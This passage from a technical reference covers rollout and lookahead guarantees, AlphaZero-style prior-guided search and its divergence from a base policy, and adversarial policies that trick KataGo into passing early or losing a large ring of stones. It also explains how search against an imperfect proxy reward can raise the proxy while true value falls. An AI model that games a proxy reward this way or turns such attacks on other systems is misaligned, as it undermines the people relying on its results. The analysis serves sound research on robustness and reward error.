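If the simulations are exact, rollout produces a policy whose value is at least as high as the base policy's in every state. This is the main theoretical reason to expect search on top of a policy to help. But the guarantee applies only to the reward used in the simulations, and the true reward may rise or fall. It also doesn't limit how far behavior moves from the base policy, and rollout, unlike best-of-N, has no cap on how much more likely it can make an output.

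### One round of policy iteration

The theory usually lets the process run forever and discounts later rewards. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The value of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards is

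Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · V^π(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows.

Policy iteration evaluates a policy π by computing Q^π for every state and action, then switches to the policy π′ that takes the action with the highest Q^π in each state, and repeats from π′. Each round improves the policy until no improvement is possible. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process ends at an optimal one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that five to ten rounds typically suffice whatever the discount factor. Value iteration, which repeats a one-step lookahead on a table of value estimates without evaluating a policy, needs 459 rounds to cut its error 100-fold at γ = 0.99.

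No one can run policy iteration on every position in chess. Rollout carries out one round of it, and only in the states the agent reaches. It estimates Q^π(s, a) by averaging over simulations, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A second round would have to simulate the rollout policy itself, and each move in those simulations would need simulations of its own. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, put one rollout move in backgammon at about a million decisions by the base player. At that rate, each second-round move would take around a trillion decisions.

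### Why the rollout policy is never worse

The base policy's value in a state is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions it might take. The rollout policy takes the action with the highest Q^π, and a maximum is at least as large as an average:

Q^π(s, π′(s)) = max_a Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s)

So following π′ for one step and π from then on is at least as good as following π throughout. The same inequality holds in the next state, so replacing the second move as well can't lower the value, and neither can replacing the third. After n replacements, the agent follows π′ for n steps, and later rewards contribute at most γ^n times the largest possible value. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state.

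The size of the gain follows from an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies, now usually called the performance difference lemma. Define the advantage of an action as how much better it is than the base policy's average, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Then

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E_π′[ A^π(s₀, a₀) + γ · A^π(s₁, a₁) + γ² · A^π(s₂, a₂) + … ]

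To prove it, we write each advantage as the expected reward plus γ · V^π of the next state minus V^π of the current one. In the discounted sum, every V^π term except the first cancels with its neighbor, leaving the total reward under π′ minus V^π(s₀).

If each decision has an advantage of 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the total gain is 0.001/(1−0.99) = 0.1, on a scale that runs to 100. The advantages are averaged over the states that the new policy visits, but they are computed from the old policy's values. Kakade and Langford call this a mismatch, because data from the old policy may contain few of the states that determine how good the new one is.

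The guarantee allows a gain of zero. A pair of toy language models from *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) can illustrate this. The aim is to find a likely sequence of words, and the base policy always writes the most likely next word. Suppose that after the word A, the model gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.45, and that B is always followed by A. Starting from A, the base policy writes A ten times, which has probability 0.55^10, or 0.25%. Rollout compares this with writing B first and then continuing greedily, which has probability 0.45 · 0.55^8, or 0.38%, so it chooses B. Repeating the comparison produces an alternating sequence with probability 0.45^5, or 1.8%, the highest possible.

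In the second model, B is followed by A with probability 0.55 and by a third word, C, with probability 0.45, and C then repeats forever. The best sequence goes to B, then C, and has probability 0.45², or about 20%. But the greedy policy returns to A after B, so a rollout that varies only one word gains nothing by choosing B and writes A ten times, like the base policy. A rollout that varies two words at a time finds the best sequence.

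### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

One round often removes most of a policy's shortfall, which the proof above does nothing to explain. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, offers an explanation from numerical analysis. The optimal value function V* solves the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max_a E[ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation has no maximum and is linear. The right-hand side of the full equation is therefore the upper envelope of many straight lines, one for each policy. Starting from an estimate Ṽ, one-step lookahead picks the policy whose line touches the envelope at Ṽ, and the value of running that policy is the solution of its linear equation. Newton's method works the same way. It replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting linear equation. Near the solution, the error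 after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a controller that steers a system to zero. In a simple instance, applying the control u changes the position from x to x + u, and each step incurs a penalty of x² + u². Suppose the base policy moves x 20% of the remaining distance to zero at every step.

| Policy | Share of distance corrected per step | Total cost from x = 1 | Excess over the optimum |
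| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 20% | 2.889 | 1.271 |
| Rollout on the base policy | 74% | 1.662 | 0.044 |
| Rollout on the rollout policy | 62.4% | 1.6182 | 0.0001 |
| Optimal policy | 61.8% | 1.6180 | 0 |

One round removes about 97% of the excess cost. Multistep lookahead starts the Newton step from a better estimate, because each extra step acts as one round of value iteration on Ṽ. The extra steps can produce a working controller from an estimate that fails with one-step lookahead. For example, if the controller assumes zero cost after the next step, it never moves under one-step lookahead, and the total cost is infinite. With two-step lookahead from the same estimate, it halves the remaining distance at each step, and the total cost is 1.667.

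Bertsekas concludes that the step taken at decision time matters more than the quality of the training before it, and that only the first step of lookahead needs to be precise. He therefore warns against discarding candidate actions at the first step, as Monte Carlo tree search often does. He also explains that lookahead can fail because Newton's method converges only from some starting points, and a learned value function may not be one of them. A better network or a longer search can fix this.

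### Lookahead with an approximate value function

Lookahead over ℓ steps considers every plan of ℓ actions, adds up the discounted rewards, adds γ^ℓ · Ṽ for the state where the plan ends, and takes the first action of the best plan. If Ṽ differs from the optimal value function by at most ε_V in any state, the resulting policy π_ℓ satisfies

V*(s) − V^π_ℓ(s) ≤ 2γ^ℓ/(1−γ) · ε_V

The bound combines two lemmas from *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, 2019). Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after ℓ steps the estimated action values are within γ^ℓ · ε_V of the optimal ones. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to twice that amount at each decision, since the best action may be underestimated by the full error and a worse one overestimated by the same amount. Adding up the discounted losses gives the factor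 1/(1−γ).

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10. With a value function that is wrong by at most 1, the bound for one-step lookahead is 18, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 10. The bound falls to 2.4 at 20 steps and 0.1 at 50, but a full 50-step tree has about 10^15 leaves even with only two actions per state.

This bound measures the distance from the optimum and makes no comparison with the base policy. If the base policy is already within 0.5 of the optimum, lookahead that is sure to come within 2.4 may make it worse. Kakade and Langford quote a version that does refer to the base policy:

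V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) − 2γε/(1−γ)

Here ε is the largest error in estimating the base policy's own value. With exact simulations, ε is zero and the improvement guarantee holds. With an arbitrary value function, the loss can be large. Suppose the base policy chooses an action that ends the episode with a reward of 1. Another action gives no reward and leads to a dead-end state whose value is 0 but which the network estimates at 2. With γ = 0.9, one-step lookahead scores the second action at 1.8 and chooses it, so the value falls from 1 to 0.

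*Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2018) restates a condition from Bertsekas that rules this out. If one-step lookahead does not lower the estimate Ṽ in any state, the lookahead policy's true value is at least Ṽ. The base policy's true value function always meets this condition, because the maximum over actions is at least the base policy's average over them. The network in the example fails it, because one more step of lookahead from the dead end lowers the estimate from 2 to 0.

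A trained network is unlikely to have a small error in every state. Kakade and Langford show that a small average error over the states the base policy visits is enough to guarantee improvement, if the agent mostly keeps to its old behavior. Their conservative policy iteration follows the new policy with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise, so the policy changes very slowly. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and an average advantage of 0.1 after rescaling all values to lie between 0 and 1, their formula sets α to 0.00025, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The guarantee does not carry over to deeper search. According to *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018), mixing in a policy from multi-step lookahead can make the result worse than the old policy unless α is large enough, even when all the values are exact.

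Repeating the round with a fitted value function can also make the value estimates grow without limit. Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021) show this with a two-state example in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm evaluates each new policy at some states and uses a linear fit to fill in the rest, and the fit magnifies the errors from round to round. Winnicki and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded if the combined number of lookahead and rollout steps is large enough.

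### Value is not behavior

The probability that the base policy gives to a candidate action appears nowhere in the comparison that rollout makes. Q^π(s, a) depends on how the base policy would play after a, but a itself can be any legal action. Suppose the base policy takes one action almost always and another one time in a million, and the simulations put the rare action ahead by 0.001. Rollout takes the rare action every time. For that decision, the KL divergence from the base policy is

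ln(1/0.000001) = 13.8 nats

Best-of-N would need about 2.7 million samples for its KL formula to reach this figure. The switch counts as a success under the improvement theorem because it raises the value by 0.001.

The gain may not be real. Suppose a game has 20 legal moves that all win half the time, and rollout plays 10,000 games for each. The standard error of each estimate is 0.005, and the move with the highest estimate will appear about 0.009 better than it is. Noise alone would therefore usually produce an apparent advantage larger than 0.001. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis note that finite simulations can only guarantee a policy within some tolerance of the full improvement, and that the number of simulations needed rises steeply as two actions get closer in value. The choice between nearly equal actions has little effect on value but can change behavior completely.

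A developer can penalize the search for departing from the learned policy. Exponential tilting, with Q^π in place of the reward, multiplies the probability of each action by e^(βQ). At β = 100, an advantage of 0.001 raises the rare action's probability from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. β would have to be about 13,800 to make the rare action as likely as the usual one. Conservative mixing also limits how far the policy moves on average. With α at 0.00025, the KL divergence for this decision is only about 0.001 nats, though the rare action still becomes about 250 times more likely.

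In the steering example too, how far the policy moves can differ from how much it improves. The base policy corrects 20% of the distance, and the rollout policy corrects 74%, which overshoots the optimal 62%. The base and rollout policies are deterministic and choose different corrections, so the KL divergence between them is infinite no matter how similar their costs are.

As the search deepens, γ^ℓ in the ℓ-step bound goes to zero, and so does the contribution of Ṽ. Deeper search therefore does not bring the policy back toward its base. Bertsekas notes that with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, a long enough lookahead is exactly optimal, however bad the value function at its leaves. Repeated policy iteration also reaches an optimal policy from any starting policy. In both cases, the policy is optimal for the proxy, which is the reward that the search adds up. If two developers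 start from very different base policies and search deeply enough against the same proxy, they end up with the same behavior, apart from ties.

The only limits on the divergence are then the base policy's support, meaning the set of actions to which it gives nonzero probability, and whatever keeps the search from being exhaustive. If the base policy gives every legal action a probability of at least one in a million, a single decision can add at most 13.8 nats, but there is no such limit for an action with zero probability. A search that considers only N actions sampled from the base policy keeps the best-of-N cap for each decision. Limits on depth and on the number of simulations also restrict the divergence, but a developer with more compute will usually relax them.

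### When the reward is wrong

The improvement guarantee survives an imperfect reward if the error is small everywhere. Write V̂ for values under the proxy reward, and suppose that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε at any step. Over a whole discounted future, the two can then differ by at most ε/(1−γ), for any policy. Applying this once to the search policy and once to the base policy gives

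V^π′(s) − V^π(s) ≥ V̂^π′(s) − V̂^π(s) − 2ε/(1−γ)

The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the deduction is 2, on a scale that runs to 100. A search that raises the proxy value by 5 therefore raises the true value by at least 3. A search with a proxy advantage of 0.001 at every step raises the proxy value by only 0.1, so the true value could fall by as much as 1.9.

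The deduction does not depend on search depth. Even the optimal policy for the proxy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) compared with the best policy for the true reward. If developers had a small, uniform ε, they could search as deeply as they liked.

The bound ε on the largest reward error is rarely known to be small. It is zero when the rules of a game supply the reward. But a reward model's accuracy is measured on a test set, which gives only the average error on similar outputs. Without a check on every possible input, the only sure limit on the largest error may be the range of the scores. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, then ε = 1 and the deduction is 2/(1−γ), twice the largest possible value.

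An exact accounting makes clear which errors matter. The true gain equals the proxy gain minus

(average overrating under the search policy − average overrating under the base policy) / (1−γ)

where each average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. A reward model that overrates everything by the same amount does no harm, because the two averages cancel. Tests on the base policy's outputs measure the second average but not the first. As with average costs under best-of-N, the average size of the error can grow by at most a factor of M if search makes no visited state and action more than M times as likely. With M at a million, which a single switch like the one above can reach, even a measured average error of 0.0001 guarantees nothing.

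### What deeper search did in practice

Backgammon is close to the ideal case for rollout because a program can simulate the dice exactly and the rules determine the score. Tesauro and Galperin tested rollouts on IBM supercomputers in the 1990s. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, and their values often differ by only about 0.01 points, so separating them takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move. The program reduced the work by dropping moves that were very unlikely to be best, or whose estimated values were too close to that of the best move so far for the difference to matter.

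They graded each player on about 800 positions by how many points it gave away per move on average. The players ranged from one that moved at random, through three simple linear networks, to TD-Gammon, a strong neural network that had learned by playing against itself. TD-Gammon was too slow to play simulated games to the end, so its rollouts stopped after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the resulting position.

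| Base player | Loss per move without search | Loss per move with rollouts | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Linear network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Linear network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Linear network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times |
| TD-Gammon, seven-step rollouts | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times |

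In full games against TD-Gammon playing without lookahead, the plain linear network lost by half a point per game without rollouts and played about even with them. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move, which would make the play in the last row superhuman. They were suspicious of that result because TD-Gammon had also supplied the grades. The size of the improvements also surprised them, since theory guarantees that each round helps but sets no minimum improvement.

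These numbers only partly fit the Newton picture. Stronger base players tended to improve by a larger factor, as one would expect from a method that converges faster near the solution. But the random player with rollouts still lost more than three times as much per move as the linear network did without search. The base policy stops mattering only in the limit of deep search, and one round of rollouts from a bad policy is far from that limit.

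Li and Bertsekas report that in practice rollout almost always performs better as the lookahead gets longer, but that artificial examples exist where it performs worse. When the base policy's values are exact, rollout at every depth is at least as good as the base policy. The theory does not guarantee that a deeper search beats a shallower one.

When the values are only estimates, search can do worse than the base policy. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found this in *Improve Agents without Retraining* when they added an exhaustive tree search to Atari-playing Rainbow agents that had trained on 50 million frames and scored above human level. The search got correct next states and rewards from the game emulator and evaluated the leaves with the agent's own value network. In many games, scores fell below those of the agent without search, sometimes to the level of random play, and the largest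 drop came at a depth of one.

A frame from Breakout illustrates the cause. The ball is falling to the left of the paddle, and the agent without search correctly moves left. The search looks one step ahead and uses the network to value each resulting state. By the end of training, the agent nearly always moved left in such positions, so the network was trained on few of the states that follow any other move. It overrates those states, so the search moves right. Across whole games, the agent and its one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite.

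Taking a maximum makes the problem worse, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be one with a large positive error. Hallak and colleagues model the value estimates as correct on average, with noise of size σ_o below the agent's own preferred action and a larger σ_e below all the others. With A actions and a depth of d, the other actions then have an undeserved head start of about

γ^d · [ √(2 ln A) · (σ_e√d − σ_o√(d−1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2 ]

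With 18 actions, a depth of two, and twice as much noise on the unfamiliar side, the bracket is about 3.9 times σ_o. Frostbite has 18 actions, the most of any game tested, and showed the most damage. The factor γ^d helps explain why greater depth eventually reduces the damage. As depth increases, more of each plan's score comes from exact rewards and less from the network.

Their correction subtracts this head start from every plan that begins with an action other than the agent's own choice. As it runs, the search estimates the noise from how much the network's value for an action changes after one step of lookahead. With the correction, search improved on the original agents at a depth of one and kept improving as the tree deepened. At a depth of four the scores more than doubled, and in BeamRider they rose roughly fivefold. In Asteroids, the uncorrected search did just as well. The researchers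 also multiplied the correction by a tuned constant, so some of the gain may depend on that tuning.

The correction makes the search less likely to depart from the base policy, though Hallak and colleagues derived it from errors in value, not from a goal of limiting departures. The failure also depended on adding search only after training. When they trained new agents with search in the loop, the network learned from the states that the search reached, and the agents needed no correction. After two days of training, the agents scored 2,093 in Asteroids at a search depth of one and 17,929 at a depth of four. The corresponding scores in Space Invaders were 675 and 2,550, while the score in Video Pinball was highest at a depth of three.

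## Tree search guided by a prior policy

Rollout ignores how likely the base policy was to choose a move, but the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses those probabilities as a prior when allocating simulations. The prior acts much like an explicit penalty for leaving the base policy, and the penalty weakens as the search gets longer. It keeps the search from dropping the base policy's usual moves too quickly, but it hardly limits how much the search can raise the probability of a rare move.

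### The selection rule

Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position. At every position on the way, it takes the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through move a, and π(a) is the prior. n(a) is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and the constant c sets the strength of the second term.

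The second term is an exploration bonus. With c = 1 and 100 visits so far, a move with a prior of 0.4 and 9 visits has a bonus of 0.4 · 10/10 = 0.4. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.1, but while it stays unvisited, its bonus grows as the search visits other moves, reaching 1 after 10,000 visits. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the same rule in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. The rule first favors moves with a high prior and few visits, and eventually favors moves with a high value.

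In evaluation matches, AlphaGo Zero then takes the most visited move. When it plays itself to generate training data, it picks each of the first 30 moves at random in proportion to the visits. It also mixes the prior at the root with 25% random noise so that the search may try any move. An empty board has 362 options, counting the pass, so the noise raises a one-in-a-million prior to about 1 in 1,450 on average.

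### What the visit counts approach

According to Weichart's *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), researchers generally assume that DeepMind found this rule by experiment. UCT, an older rule without a prior, provably converges to the optimal policy. Its bonus, c·√(ln N/(1 + n(a))), grows more slowly with N. AlphaZero's rule got a theoretical justification only later, when *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the rule's visit counts approximately solve an optimization problem.

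Write π̂(a) for the share of visits that move a has received, with one extra visit added to every move to avoid dividing by zero. If there are |A| legal moves,

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N) and λ_N = c · √N / (|A| + N)

The selection score then becomes Q(a) + λ_N · π(a)/π̂(a). Suppose for now that the values Q(a) do not change. Grill and colleagues prove that π̂ tracks the policy π̄ that maximizes, over all policies y,

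Σ_a y(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(π ‖ y)

The first part is the average value of y according to the search. The second is a penalty for differing from the prior.

To see why, consider shifting a little probability from one move to another. At the maximum no such shift can help, so the derivative Q(a) + λ_N · π(a)/y(a) must be the same number α for every move. This derivative is the selection score with y in place of π̂. The search always gives the next visit to the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that score, so the scores draw together. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, accordingly describe π̄ as the policy that makes all the scores equal. Solving for it gives

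π̄(a) = λ_N · π(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Grill and colleagues also show that the next visit never goes to a move that already has more than its share under π̄. If π̄ stays constant, each move's share of visits differs from its share under π̄ by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). This bound is 2 percentage points for three moves and 100 simulations. It is a loose 18 points for 362 moves and the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero used in training.

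Once N is much larger than the number of moves, λ_N is about c/√N. A search that runs 100 times as long therefore has about a tenth of the penalty.

Weichart reverses the argument, starting from a bonus without a prior, deriving the penalty it implies and adding the prior to that penalty. For UCT, the resulting penalty uses a different measure of distance, related to the Hellinger distance. For a rule that accounts for variance, the method produces new versions whose main bonus is proportional to the standard deviation of a move's results. These versions matched or beat the standard rules on a range of benchmarks without extra computation. They also reduce the prior's influence wherever a move's evaluations agree, which is sensible if agreement means the evaluations are right.

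### How far the prior lets search move

A bound on the divergence follows from the closed form. The derivation here is not Grill and colleagues' own, though it relies on their formula and on an upper limit that they prove for α. That limit is Q_max + λ_N, where Q_max is the highest value of any move. If α were larger, α − Q(a) would exceed λ_N for every move, so every move would have less than its prior probability and the total would fall short of 1. Hence, for every move,

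π(a)/π̄(a) = (α − Q(a))/λ_N ≤ 1 + (Q_max − Q_min)/λ_N

Taking logarithms and averaging over the base policy gives

KL(π ‖ π̄) ≤ ln[ 1 + (Q_max − Q_min)/λ_N ]

Since λ_N is about c/√N, the right-hand side grows like half of ln N. In a long search, quadrupling the number of simulations adds about 0.69 nats to the bound.

This divergence has the base policy first, so it averages over what the base policy would have done. It is large when search drops moves that the base policy often plays. The measure used elsewhere in this reference has the search policy first. Its only general cap is ln(1/π_min), the surprisal of the least likely move, and any policy satisfies that cap.

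Suppose there are three moves with priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the search values them at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. With c = 1, the closed form gives the following, where N is rounded to match λ:

| Simulations | λ | Share of the third move | KL, search policy first (nats) | KL, base policy first (nats) | Bound on KL with base policy first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
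| 1,000 | 0.032 | 69% | 2.55 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 90% | 3.83 | 2.24 | 2.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99% | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.62 |

Most of the change happens between 100 and 10,000 simulations, as λ falls below the third move's advantage of 0.1. After that, the divergence with the search policy as its first argument can grow only slightly, because it can't exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats.

A lower prior on the third move would barely have slowed this down. Because α is always above Q_max, moves valued at least g below the best have a combined share of at most λ_N/g, a bound that does not depend on the prior. At 10,000 simulations, the first two moves can keep no more than 10% between them. If the third move's prior were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, its share would still be 90%. The divergence with the search policy first would be 12.1 nats, but the divergence with the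 prior first, which the search implicitly penalizes, would be only 2.3 nats.

Other methods raise the probability of such a move much less. Best-of-10,000 can raise a one-in-a-million response to at most 1%. Exponential tilting, which results from putting the search policy first in the penalty, would raise the move to about 2% at the same λ. Frankston and Howard mention tilting as a possible replacement for AlphaZero's formula. They find it appealing and easy to calculate, but suspect that it lowers the probability of the least-favored moves too much.

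### Values that change during the search

The calculations above assume that the search knows every value from the start. A real search has to visit a move before it can value it, so a low prior can long delay the discovery of a good move. AlphaGo Zero starts unvisited moves at a value of 0. In the example, the third move's score begins at 0.01 · √N, while the other two stay slightly above 0.5, so the third gets its first visit only after about 2,700 simulations. At 100 simulations, its share of visits is therefore zero instead of 10%. If the first visit returns 0.6, the search then visits the move repeatedly, and by 10,000 simulations the move has about 73% of the visits instead of 90%.

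A move with a prior of one in a million would get its first visit after about 250 billion simulations. So the prior mainly limits which moves the search examines, and has much less influence on how it ranks them afterward. A move with a low prior can still quickly receive most of the visits if its starting value is high.

The values of visited moves change too, because the search improves its play further down the tree. Frankston and Howard give an example. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. With a uniform prior, the second choice is worth −0.5 on average, so a search that used this average would go left. A search with about 1,000 simulations comes to pick the 2 almost every time, which raises the value of going right to 1.98, and it goes right with a probability of 98.4%. The closed form describes the policy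 for a given set of values, but it doesn't predict how those values will change.

The bound also applies only to π̄, not to the most visited move, which AlphaGo Zero plays in matches. If the search policy always plays one move, the divergence is infinite with the base policy as the first argument, and log(1/p) with the search policy as the first argument, where p is the move's prior probability. In the three-move example, with fixed values, the most visited move switches from the first to the third at about 350 simulations, and the second divergence jumps from 0.11 to 4.61 nats.

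Rescaling the values can also change how far the search moves from the prior. Grill and colleagues' implementation rescales them so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. If those two values originally differ by only 0.01, a difference of 0.001 becomes 0.1, and the search moves as far from the prior as it would for a difference of 0.1 without rescaling.

### What search has added in practice

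In 2017, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in an internal tournament both with and without search. Without search, the network played its most likely move and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher is expected to win 75% of games. If the formula holds for a gap of 2,130 points, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even so, its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015.

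Few tasks benefit this much from search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment, so it doesn't need to know the rules. They ran it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialized policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

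| Use of tree search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| One step of lookahead for training targets, no search for acting | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but no search at test time | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and search at test time | 100% |

By the end of training, the network's weights already captured most of the benefit of search. In a direct comparison, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points, and only small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained strongly from it. On the seven tasks other than Go, raising the budget from the usual 10–50 simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned model compounded. Searching with an exact simulator instead raised the median by only about 2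 points over the baseline, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. Part of the Ms. Pacman gain may be unrealistic, because the simulator includes information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

They also replaced the prior-guided search with a breadth-first one, which expands every action and then picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search that had looked at all five did substantially worse than the network's policy alone. The values were probably unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes, a problem that Hallak and colleagues later found in Atari agents. MuZero's prior had kept its search away from those actions. A low prior can make the search miss good actions, but it also reduces the search's exposure to value errors, at least while the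 values come from a network that has seen few of the states those actions lead to.

Search can also need a learned policy to find good actions at all. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) tested planners that controlled a simulated humanoid robot by sampling 2,000 candidate action sequences. On the hardest task, reaching a series of target poses, a trained agent scored about 730. Sampling from a generic bell curve scored 9, and adding planning with an exact simulator raised that to only 10 or 11. A pretrained policy that couldn't see the target scored 36 alone and 178 with the same kind of planning. But when the task was walking forward, planning with the exact simulator lowered the pretrained policy's score from 277 to 187 with one planner and 112 with the other. These planners looked 30 steps ahead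 and had no value function to estimate rewards beyond that.

Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact policy π̄ throughout a scaled-down MuZero. With 5 simulations per move in Ms. Pacman, the modified program did much better than the original. Five visits can't represent a fine-grained distribution over as many as 18 actions, and the counts take many more visits to reflect a promising discovery. From about 24 simulations, the two versions performed similarly. This fits the theory that the counts approach π̄ as the search gets longer.

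Frankston and Howard use π̄ to build a faster search, RMCTS. Ordinary tree search must finish one simulation before choosing the path of the next, so the network evaluates positions in small batches and the hardware is often idle. RMCTS distributes all the simulations in advance according to the prior. The network can then evaluate all positions at a given depth together, and RMCTS uses the closed form to compute policies and values from the bottom of the tree upward. For a single position, RMCTS is often more than 40 times faster than ordinary tree search.

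RMCTS is slightly weaker than ordinary tree search with the same number of simulations, because it can't redirect simulations toward moves that turn out well. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 simulations to its opponent's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and used 0.18 seconds of computing time per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for its opponent. Networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

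Distributing simulations by the prior also brings back a limit like best-of-N's. RMCTS gives a move with prior p an average of p(N − 1) simulations, and it never plays a move that receives none. The chance that it simulates the move, and therefore the chance that it plays it, is at most p(N − 1). With 512 simulations, it would play a one-in-a-million move at most about once in 2,000 decisions, whatever value the network assigned to it. Frankston and Howard plan a version that explores repeatedly and shifts simulations toward the moves that did well, which would loosen this limit.

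### Adversaries that beat KataGo

A deeper search might correct the network's mistake or repeat it many times. Go is a good test because the rules supply an exact reward and only the network's evaluations can be wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero-style search. The attacking programs could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

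Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It won 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, or 88% if the attacker also modeled KataGo's search exactly.

They then blocked this trick with a hard-coded rule and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Human amateurs beat this attacker easily, but it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of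 these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search helped, but very slowly, probably because the errors at the leaves of the tree are not independent. Averaging over many simulations removes noise, but if the network misjudges every position before the ring is captured, the average is just as wrong. The search can correct this error only through lines that continue as far as the capture, and the prior may send few simulations down those lines. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid way to improve robustness but won't produce a fully robust program by itself.

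KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against each of the resulting networks and against one they had put through nine rounds of attack and defense themselves.

| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's win rate with less search by KataGo | With more search by KataGo |
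| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of defense | Ring, last attacker of the series | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of defense | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

Changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go network based on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional design, and a ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

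In the last row of the table, search repaired the error almost completely. Another attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but also became less effective with more search. A human would make neither kind of mistake, so how silly a mistake is does not by itself explain whether search fixes it. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring a program's robustness by how fast its win rate against an attacker rises with search. As a baseline, they used the program's improvement against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. None of the defended networks improved that fast against the strongest attackers.

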